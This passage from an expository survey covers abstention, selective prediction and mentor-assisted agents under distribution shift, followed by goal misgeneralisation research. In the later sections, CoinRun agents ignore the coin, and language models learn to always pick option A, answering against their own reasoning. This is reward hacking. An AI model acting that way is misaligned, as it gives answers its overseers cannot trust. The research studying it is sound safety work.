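*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also fits a polynomial to the labelled data and then filters the test inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) starts from methods that need less computation but can only accept or reject an entire test set. It divides the inputs into regions, runs one of these methods on each region, and rejects only those that fail. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends selective prediction to agents that act over many steps.

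The networks in an ensemble are a tiny sample of the version space, so they can agree on an answer that the data don't settle. Their agreement is still commonly used as a shortcut for deciding that the data do settle it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement* considers a version space with 2ᵐ members, where *m* is the number of unobserved cells. With 30 such cells, it has over a billion members, and agreement among a few of them doesn't guarantee that the others agree.

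The sample is also biased, because the same training procedure tends to choose similar rules. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble on a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then tested it at distances not in its training data. Its average error was 2.42, but the disagreement between its members was only 9% as large, because they all continued in straight lines in about the same direction. Disagreement in an ensemble therefore shows that an answer is open, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is settled.

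### Bounds from smoothness

When the output is a number, the surviving rules rarely agree exactly, but the system can report the lowest and highest values they allow. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) obtain such a range by assuming that a derivative of the curve stays within the limits observed in the data.

Suppose the data end at x = 5, where the curve's value is 10, and the curve's slope within the data is always between 1 and 3. If the slope stays in that range, the value is between 12 and 16 at x = 7, and between 20 and 40 at x = 15. A system that only has to decide whether the value exceeds a safety limit of 25 can answer "no" at x = 7 but should abstain at x = 15.

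The same method works with higher derivatives. If *q* is the order of the derivative, the value at a point *x* to the right of a data point x₀ is

f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + … + D (x − x₀)^q / q!

Here D is the unknown value of the *q*-th derivative somewhere between the two points. Setting D to the lowest and highest values this derivative takes inside the data gives the lower and upper bounds.

We can try this on the curve x², known between −3 and 3. Its slope there ranges from −6 to 6, so the bounds at x = 6 are −9 and 27. The true value, 36, is outside these bounds because the slope keeps increasing beyond the data. The ReLU network in the first section predicted 27, the upper bound, because it continued at the steepest slope in the data. If we bound the second derivative instead, which is 2 throughout the data, both bounds are 36.

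The data don't show which derivative will stay within its limits, so choosing one means choosing a hypothesis class. A second-derivative bound would fail for a curve like x³, whose second derivative also keeps growing. In practice the system must also estimate the derivatives from noisy measurements, which is harder for higher orders.

### Which distant queries did the wave pattern settle?

Rocha and colleagues studied a wave pattern they call a radial chirp, which shows how far such choices can change the verdict. Its value at a point (x, y) is sin(u), where u = x² + y² is the squared distance from the centre. They sampled 1,200 training points from a quarter ring with radii between 1 and 2.2, so u ranged from 1 to 4.84. Their distant queries had radii from 2.2 to 4, so u went up to 16.

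A sine wave repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. A query at *u* = 8 therefore has the same answer as a point at *u* = 1.72, which is inside the training range. Queries with *u* between 7.28 and 11.12, or between 13.57 and 16, also match a point in that range. These two intervals make up 56.2% of the distant region, which accounts for the 56.3% of sampled queries mentioned in the first section.

This percentage assumes we know that the pattern repeats but not its formula. If we knew the rule was sin(u), we could calculate every answer. The table shows what the data determine under different assumptions, treating all values inside the training ring as known.

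| What we assume about the rule | Same radii, new angles | Greater radii |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing settled | nothing settled |
| It depends only on distance from the centre | all settled | nothing settled |
| It depends only on *u* and repeats every 2π | all settled | about 56% settled |
| It is sin(u) | all settled | all settled |

Rocha and colleagues used the third assumption to divide the distant queries into settled and open ones, then checked whether the usual uncertainty scores could tell them apart. On average, the settled queries were further from the nearest training point (1.16 compared with 0.82), and an ensemble of six networks disagreed more about them (0.78 compared with 0.57). Both scores therefore ranked the settled queries as less answerable. When reversed, the rankings separate the two groups with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67.

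The direction of this result depends partly on the range of queries tested. The nearest band of distant queries is open, and the outermost band is settled. If the queries had covered only values of *u* from 7.28 to 13.57, the settled ones would have been closer, and the distance score would have ranked them correctly. The result still shows that distance cannot reveal a repeating pattern, whichever way the ranking comes out.

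The ensemble had good reason to be uncertain about its answers. Its error was 4.43 on the settled queries and 4.21 on the open ones, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. It would have been right to abstain on both groups. An abstention on the settled queries would be false only for a system that could use the repetition to find the answer.

### Can only an exact model know its limits?

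Rocha and colleagues conclude that only a model that commits to a hypothesis within an exact class can certify what its training data do not determine. Their evidence comes from a program that searched formulas built from a fixed list of operations. The program recovered sin(x² + y²) from the raw coordinates with a mean squared error of about 10⁻³², and the next best distinct formula was worse by about thirty orders of magnitude. A neural network with sine units fitted the training points much better than a ReLU network did, but it still had large errors at new radii, which its low training error did not indicate.

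One objection is that the researchers put the sine function on the list. When they removed it, the program returned a wrong formula without warning. The formula passed their statistical test for standing out from its rivals, scoring 64 against a threshold of 27. Only its poor fit revealed the problem, because its mean squared error of 0.022 was far larger than the noise could produce. If the measurements had been noisy enough to produce an error that large, the fit would have looked acceptable.

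They reply that neural networks also depend on built-in assumptions, from their architecture and training procedure. A list of operations at least lets other people read and dispute the assumptions, which helps anyone auditing the system but does not make the assumptions true. The formula search's predictions at distant points were certain because someone had supplied a class that contained the right answer.

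The word "only" is also too strong if it means the learner must commit to a single hypothesis. With thresholds, a learner can tell that 4 is open because it has not settled on one cut-off. Rejectron limits errors for any class of finite VC dimension that contains the true rule, and Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds need an assumption about one derivative but no formula. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem. They are still right that an uncertainty score cannot certify which answers are open unless something also limits which rules could be true.

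## Stopping or asking for help while acting

Each action a driving program takes leads to a new situation in which it must act again, whereas a classifier's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A program whose actions affect the situations it faces later is called an agent, and its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy.

Mistakes can compound when a learned system acts. Suppose an agent that imitates human drivers makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations like those in its training data. Over 100 such steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. That mistake may take the car somewhere no driver in the data ever went, where another mistake is more likely. Some mistakes, such as a crash, can't be undone by driving well afterwards.

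### Heaven or Hell

An agent could find out which actions are harmful by trying them all, but not if one of them is fatal. For example, an agent might have to choose between two buttons. One leads to a place where it earns a point at every step forever, and the other to a place where it never earns anything. In another possible world the buttons are swapped, and the agent can't tell which world it is in until it has pressed one. Each button is disastrous in one of the worlds, and choosing by coin toss loses half the points on average in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

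Researchers measure such losses as regret, which is a reference policy's total reward minus the learner's. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, because its average regret per step then shrinks towards zero. In Heaven or Hell, every learner's regret is proportional to T in at least one of the worlds.

Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, because it either returns to the start after each attempt or can reach every state from every other. Some researchers compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent in an inescapable trap where all actions are equally bad performs perfectly. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that learners with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. An agent that gets only one attempt needs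 demonstrations, someone to ask, or a default action that is certain to be safe.

### Imitation that stops at the first disagreement

Suppose an expert drives on dry roads while a computer records both what the car encounters and how the expert steers. The expert also drives on snow, but there we have only dashcam footage, without the steering commands. *Learning When to Stop* gives an algorithm for this situation, SeqRejectron, which applies the agreement rule of the previous section to a whole sequence of actions:

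1. Find the version space, here the policies in the class that match the expert's action at every step of the labelled demonstrations.
2. Choose any one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the unlabelled recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of other policies from the version space, called validators.
4. Run the base policy in the new environment for as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

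The rules "take bends at normal speed" and "take bends at normal speed unless the road is white" both fit the dry-road demonstrations. If one is the base policy and the other is a validator, the car stops at the first snowy bend because the two rules disagree there.

The algorithm must be complete, meaning that it rarely stops in the training environment, and sound, meaning that in the new environment its expected cost until it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same stretch. Both conditions are needed because a policy could be complete by never stopping or sound by stopping immediately.

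The expert's policy is some unknown member of the version space. The danger is a late stop, where the base policy departs from the expert's before any validator objects. Suppose we accept late stops on a share ρ of the recordings. The paper proves that there is a way to draw sets of at most 1/ρ validators, rounded up, that keeps the expected share of late stops within ρ, whichever policy in the version space is the expert's. For ρ = 5%, that is at most 20 validators, regardless of how long the episodes are or how many policies the version space contains.

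The proof relies on symmetry. If we draw 21 policies independently from the same distribution, the chance that the last one disagrees with the base policy before any of the others do is at most 1 in 21. So at least one of the other 20 will usually raise the alarm in time. A theorem from game theory extends this result to an expert that was not drawn at random.

The main guarantee covers a finite class of deterministic policies that contains the expert's. Let |Π| be the number of policies, *m* the number of labelled demonstrations, *n* the number of unlabelled recordings, and C the largest possible cost of an episode. The designer picks a tolerance η and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. With *k* equal to log₂(5/δ) rounded up, define

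Z = (k⌈2/η⌉ + 1) ln|Π| + ln(5/δ)

Apart from a small allowance for inexact computation, the algorithm stops in at most a share Z/m of training-environment episodes, and its extra cost in the new environment is at most

C (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

With 1,000 policies, 100,000 examples of each kind, η = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the algorithm uses up to 280 validators, stops in at most 1.9% of training-environment episodes, and has an extra cost of at most 15% of C. The number of steps affects the formula only through C and the number of policies. Running the earlier Rejectron algorithm separately at every step would need a number of examples that grows with the square of the episode's length.

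This guarantee does not limit how often the agent stops in the new environment, and after a large shift the agent may stop in nearly every episode. The guarantee also requires recordings of the expert in that environment, which may not exist before deployment.

The researchers tested an approximate version in five simulated tasks, with 30 labelled demonstrations each, and let the expert take over when the agent stopped. The table shows how much this closed the gap between the expert and an imitator that never stops.

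| Task | Change in the new environment | Share of the gap closed | Training-environment episodes with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Outside Pendulum, a simpler rule that stopped when enough members of an ensemble disagreed did about as well. The validators' ability to disagree mattered more than the choice of rule. In BipedalWalker, validators that were near-copies of the base policy closed only 16% of the gap, while validators with extra training to disagree on the new recordings closed 51%. The extra training partly remedies the weakness of ensembles described in the previous section.

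In Space Invaders, the expert sometimes chooses at random between actions, so a single disagreement between policies means little. The researchers added up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and had the agent stop once the total passed a limit. With handovers in 5% of training-environment episodes, this closed 68% of the gap. Counting how often the policies' most likely actions differed closed 4%.

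### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to end the task when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), a mentor shows the agent what to do in the current situation when asked, and the agent learns only from these answers.

At each step *t*, an action *y* in situation *x* has a probability μ_t(x, y) of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product

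μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Small chances of failure at each step lower a product much more than an average. An agent that survives each step with probability 99.9% has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, and the researchers want it to approach zero as T grows.

The agent can use an old answer in a new situation only if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. The model assumes what the researchers call local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then for some constant L,

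|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

If L = 1 and the only guide is the mentor's action in a situation 0.01 away, following it adds at most one percentage point to the risk at that step.

Even with this assumption, the agent may have to ask constantly. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in any other section. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per step. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most about 1,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of the others. Its chance of surviving a million steps is about 0.001%, although the mentor would certainly survive. The researchers prove that the same happens to any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, if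 the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

They then restrict the mentor's policy to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. A finite VC dimension is sufficient, provided that no small set of situations comes up too often. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and usually acts on a policy drawn according to the weights. The agent occasionally asks for help at random to keep learning. It also asks when a situation is unfamiliar, meaning too far from every earlier situation in which it asked for this reason and the mentor took the action the agent now plans to take. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds.

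Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents whose actions determine the next situation and who want reward as well as survival. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and goes their own way, so an agent in Hell gets no credit for making the best of it. The total regret is at most T + 1 times a bound on the extra risk the agent takes over all its steps, roughly because one irreversible mistake can cost the reward from every step that follows. This bound on extra risk shrinks as T grows, so the regret grows more slowly than T. Both the regret and the number of questions are at most of the order of

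T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. There are further factors for L, the complexity of the policy class and the size of the region the agent visits. Leaving those out, the exponent gives:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 3% | 10,000 |
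| 2 | 0.833 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without ever trying a fatal action. But it does not guarantee a useful saving in the mentor's time for inputs like camera images, because the agent's questions have to cover the whole space of situations, which grows exponentially with its dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of existing demonstrations could improve the bounds considerably. Their algorithm also has to compute distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

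### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses probabilities rather than distances. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which predict its observations and rewards. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose worst result among these models is best.

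Suppose there are four models and two possible plans, with these expected rewards:

| World-model | Probability | Usual route | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its average reward takes the new route, which is worth 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the usual one. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 considers only A and B and also takes the new route. With β = 0.95 it includes C, under which the new route is worth nothing, so it takes the usual one. With β = 0.99 it also includes D, so every plan has a worst case of zero and the agent asks its mentor to act. It also asks, with some randomness, when the mentor could earn much more than the agent's worst case, according to its models.

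Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event E that a sufficiently simple computation can detect. Consider a model that agrees with the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience before E can count against this model, because it has made the same predictions as the truth. If *w* is its initial probability, then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

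1 − (1 − β)/w

The designers don't have to describe E, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it as dangerous, as long as the mentor would never cause it. But if *w* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, so the agent has to consider even very improbable models. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and beneficial novelty, and it protects against E only until E has happened once. The agent is an idealisation that nobody could run except with very simple models.

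*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler successor. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent can expect little improvement from a new scheme, which it believes could bring a large loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. With L = 100, if the best plan has a 2% chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise worth 1, its value is −1.02, so the mentor takes over.

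The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times so that it can learn from the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, whereas the 2020 agent had no such rate. The handovers become rarer only slowly. On the schedule in their theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99 (a reward one step later counts for 99% as much), a random handover at step one million lasts about 230 steps and the next begins about 100 steps after it ends, so the mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. At step one billion, the share is about a quarter.

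### Delegating to an imperfect adviser

Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action, but it can otherwise be mediocre.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the world and the adviser. It picks one at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because the adviser takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the adviser act instead and learns from what the adviser does. It removes hypotheses whose probability becomes very small, so it can act alone more often as it learns.

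If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret against the best possible policy is on the order of H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, before constant factors. One of those factors grows as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The result also assumes a finite number of states, but a real agent may never be in exactly the same state twice.

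| Agent | What the helper must do | What else the guarantee requires | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Show their own action when asked | Exact distances and a learnable class of policies | Nearly the mentor's reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | Act when asked, and never cause the catastrophe | The true world is among the models | At least the mentor's reward in the long run |
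| Ebtekar and Cohen | The same | The same | About the best mentor's reward or more, at a known rate |
| Kosoy | Take only safe actions, and sometimes the best one | Finite lists of states and hypotheses | Nearly the best possible reward |

Each of these agents avoids the Heaven or Hell problem because a mentor already knows which button not to press. If the mentor doesn't know either, Kosoy's guarantee no longer applies, and the others ensure only that the agent will do about as badly as the mentor.

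### With nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive to provide for every deployed system. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can only commit to an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing gives a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs.

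Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every action. Here, a single careless trial can have infinite expected regret if the reward falls steadily with distance and very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. But an agent that never commits learns nothing, because abstaining doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. If every input is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will shrink.

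Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of ln T from the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. For a million rounds, the boundary is at about 13.8. If L = 1, the agent can't lose much more than 14 on any trial inside the boundary, which is tolerable over a million rounds. The algorithm divides the area inside the boundary into small cells and commits in each one until doing so proves harmful there.

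The agent explores unfamiliar inputs when the worst possible outcome is tolerable and abstains when it isn't. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T, although the bound again worsens quickly with dimension. When the agent abstains, it never finds out whether committing would have been harmless. If it abstains for this reason on 5% of a million inputs, it gives up at most 50,000 points.

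However, a loss of 14 points must actually be tolerable. In the model, an error counts as irreparable only relative to the rewards available over T rounds, so a long enough run could make up for any loss. Designers would have to set a tighter boundary if one of the losses inside it were a death.

### When stopping is the dangerous action

All of this assumes that the agent can withhold safely. Vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a fallback should reach, commonly by slowing down, pulling over and stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases in which stopping caused trouble. About ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several vehicles pulled over because of severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, and in 2026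 one reportedly stopped near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. These reports show that a stationary car can still do harm, but they can't show whether stopping does more harm than good, because nobody reports the crashes that it prevents.

According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), motorway lanes are especially risky places to stop because other traffic is much faster, while the hard shoulder is usually the least risky. A vehicle that has stopped in a lane should therefore try to move on or reach the shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings isn't carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

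We can treat the decision to stop as Chow's rule with a penalty for abstaining that depends on where the system is. Suppose a car on a motorway no longer recognises the road markings, and has a 3% chance of a serious crash if it carries on slowly, 5% if it stops in its lane and 1% if it moves to the hard shoulder. It should move to the shoulder or, if the shoulder is blocked, carry on slowly, even though its uncertainty about the markings has not changed. On a quiet street where stopping carries a risk of 0.2%, it should stop.

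SeqRejectron's soundness condition ignores what happens after the agent stops, so a car that halts in a motorway lane and is hit a minute later can still satisfy it. A second version of the guarantee covers the rest of the episode, but assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

The mentor models have a similar gap because they assume the mentor acts in the same step in which the agent asks. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car whose mentor needs ten seconds to respond travels 300 metres before it gets an answer, and it can crash in that time even if it follows the algorithm exactly. To keep the guarantee, designers would have to find an action that is safe while the agent waits, or count the delay as part of the mentor's own performance.

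Pessimistic agents have an advantage here because they evaluate stopping like any other action. If a model that the agent considers probable enough predicts that stopping in the fast lane would be disastrous, the agent will avoid stopping there. But when every option looks disastrous, it needs the mentor to respond immediately. Kosoy's agent also needs its adviser to act at once, and an adviser who takes over after the agent has entered a trap can't get it out.

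The bandit result depends most directly on the assumption that abstaining is harmless. If abstaining causes a known loss, designers can subtract it and compare abstaining with committing as before. If either action might be catastrophic and the agent can't tell which, it faces the same problem as in Heaven or Hell.

Designers can reduce these dangers by making the agent check for unfamiliar conditions while it can still withhold safely, for instance before it joins the motorway. In SeqRejectron's tests on one version of Space Invaders, the agent handed over so late that it did worse than if it had never handed over.

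## When training behaviour fits more than one goal

An agent that can ask a mentor for help still needs a rule for when to ask. Most such rules respond to signs of trouble, such as hesitation between actions or an unfamiliar scene. They can miss cases where the agent stays skilful in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail outside its training. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible, for instance because it gets stuck. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only during training. The paper describes goal misgeneralisation as potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can bring about worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

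"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say a system has a goal if its behaviour can be seen as performing some task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents that task. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could do the intended task in the new setting with little retraining. Otherwise they call it a capability failure.

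### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the far left of each level, a single coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles between them kill on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level.

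When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, and more variation helped further. Small variations helped less in a maze game where the cheese was usually in the top right corner. Agents kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around the corner.

They also looked at what the CoinRun agent had learned in place of the coin. Its training method, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The researchers then let the agent pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, although the critic rated the spot just before the wall highest. In place of the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall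 and the actor had learned to move right.

### Why the wrong goal can survive training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how this can happen even when some training levels separate the two goals. Suppose the reward per level is between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. Always ignoring the coin lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the optimum, so it may produce an agent that does this. The same agent could lose nearly all the available reward if, after training, the coin is away from the end in every level.

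The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to make a large difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ignores the coin, an adversary that chooses the levels will keep moving the coin until the agent learns to pursue it. They prove that an agent whose largest shortfall is within ε of the minimum achievable is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than agents trained in the ordinary way, but sometimes still did. The approach also requires designers to produce levels that distinguish the possible goals and to reward the agent correctly in them.

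It is hard to guess which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target, so a designer who looked only at the latest stage could predict the wrong behaviour.

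### Language models that learned to choose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of the coin problem for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for correct answers, but the correct answer was always option A. When they shuffled the options after training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% when the correct answer's position had not been fixed in training. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut, but size alone did not predict which models would resist it.

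The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, two of the runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions.

Some of the models had kept their mathematical skill and showed it in their written reasoning. On 66% of all questions, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the wrong option even though its reasoning supported the correct one, as judged by another language model. A mechanical check for the correct number in the reasoning put the share at 19%. In such cases, a program that compares the reasoning with the chosen option could detect the conflict and withhold the answer. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the study does not show how strongly more capable models would resist.

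### Requests that come too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help. They trained the agent on levels with the coin always at the right, and trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin placed at random. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step. They tested each rule for when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the rules at equal rates of asking, without setting a penalty for using the expert's time.

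Five of the triggers used the agent's scores for its possible actions. It asked when one of these was low:

- the highest probability it gave to any action
- the highest raw score
- the probability of the action it had picked
- the raw score of that action

The fifth trigger was high entropy in the agent's action probabilities. The researchers set the thresholds from values recorded on the training levels. For example, if the agent asked whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of those values, it asked on about 20% of steps.

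The agent collected more coins with each of the five triggers than it did acting without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But the agent seldom asked for help when it encountered the coin. It made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. This makes sense if the agent had learned to go right, because it would have a clear action to take until it reached the wall, where the level would normally have ended.

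The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that fits a small sphere around familiar data and measures how far a new input is from the centre. On raw screen images, it barely beat the action-based triggers, possibly because the coin occupies too few pixels for its position to stand out. It worked better on the agent's internal features, but even then the researchers found no link between the coin's appearance and the requests.

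An agent that asked for help at random did about as well as these detectors and significantly better than the action-based triggers. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has missed the coin. For example, an agent that asks on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in the 20 steps before it passes the coin, although one step of help may not be enough. The experiment therefore shows that help is useful, but gives no evidence that the triggers chose good moments to ask for it.

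*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The CoinRun levels varied in difficulty but not in the coin's position, so this is mainly evidence about agents that lack skill.

### A difference the agent does not represent

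Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two policies on the test levels to decide only when to ask. Designers normally can't do this, because they don't have the test levels in advance. Both policies collected far more coins than any of the triggers, and more than the expert did alone.

| What the policy could see | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
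|---|---|---|
| The raw screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given only the agent's features had learned to ask for help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that these features do not represent the coin.

That would explain why no trigger based on those features could work. Suppose two scenes differ only in the coin's position, and the network computes the same features *e* for both. Any score s(*e*) is then the same for both, so the agent asks in both scenes or in neither. A stricter threshold makes it ask more often, but the coin's position still has no effect on whether it asks. The same limit applies to the network whose features for dogs overlapped with its features for cats.

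"At all" may be too strong. The ledge strategy could have worked well enough that the policy never needed a faint signal about the coin. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed randomly placed coins somewhat less often than they would have if the coins had been invisible. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the features alone would test this more directly.

Representing the coin wouldn't be enough either. The novelty detector that used the raw screen had the coin in its input but hardly helped, because nothing marked the coin as more important than the scenery. The policy that asked at the right moments had learned to do so from rewards on the test levels. Without such rewards, a system needs another way to work out which differences could matter to its goal.

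### Treating the stated reward as evidence

One way is to consider what else the designer could have meant. Inverse reward design does this for agents that plan using a reward someone has written down. The written reward may be incomplete, whereas in CoinRun it was correct and the agent learned something else. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a robot whose designer expects it to cross grass and dirt, and writes a reward without thinking of lava. The robot treats this reward as evidence about what the designer wants, as follows:

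1. Consider many possible true rewards. Each is a list of weights *w* on features of a route, such as how many squares of grass it crosses.
2. Work out how the robot would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward, and call the average features of that behaviour φ.
3. Assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If *w* is the true reward, the probability of the written one is then proportional to exp(β *w*·φ), where a larger β means a more competent designer.
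4. Use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each *w* is, given the written reward.
5. Draw a sample of likely rewards and choose the route whose worst result among them is best.

Since the training environment had no lava, the weight on lava makes no difference in step 3. Every value for it remains as probable as it was at the start.

Suppose each dirt square subtracts 1 point, the written reward gives lava 0 points, and the robot considers three equally likely values for lava. A short route crosses five dirt squares and one lava square, and a long route crosses nine dirt squares.

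| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| Average result | −5 | −9 |
| Worst result | −15 | −9 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible goals takes the short route through the lava, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. It avoids the lava only if it plans for the worst case.

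The worst case also depends on where the zero point of each candidate reward is set. If every candidate gives the robot's starting position a value of zero, the robot tends to stay there when the candidates disagree widely. If zero is the value of typical behaviour from training, the robot looks for a route like the ones it took in training. This second choice worked best in the tests, probably because such a route usually existed.

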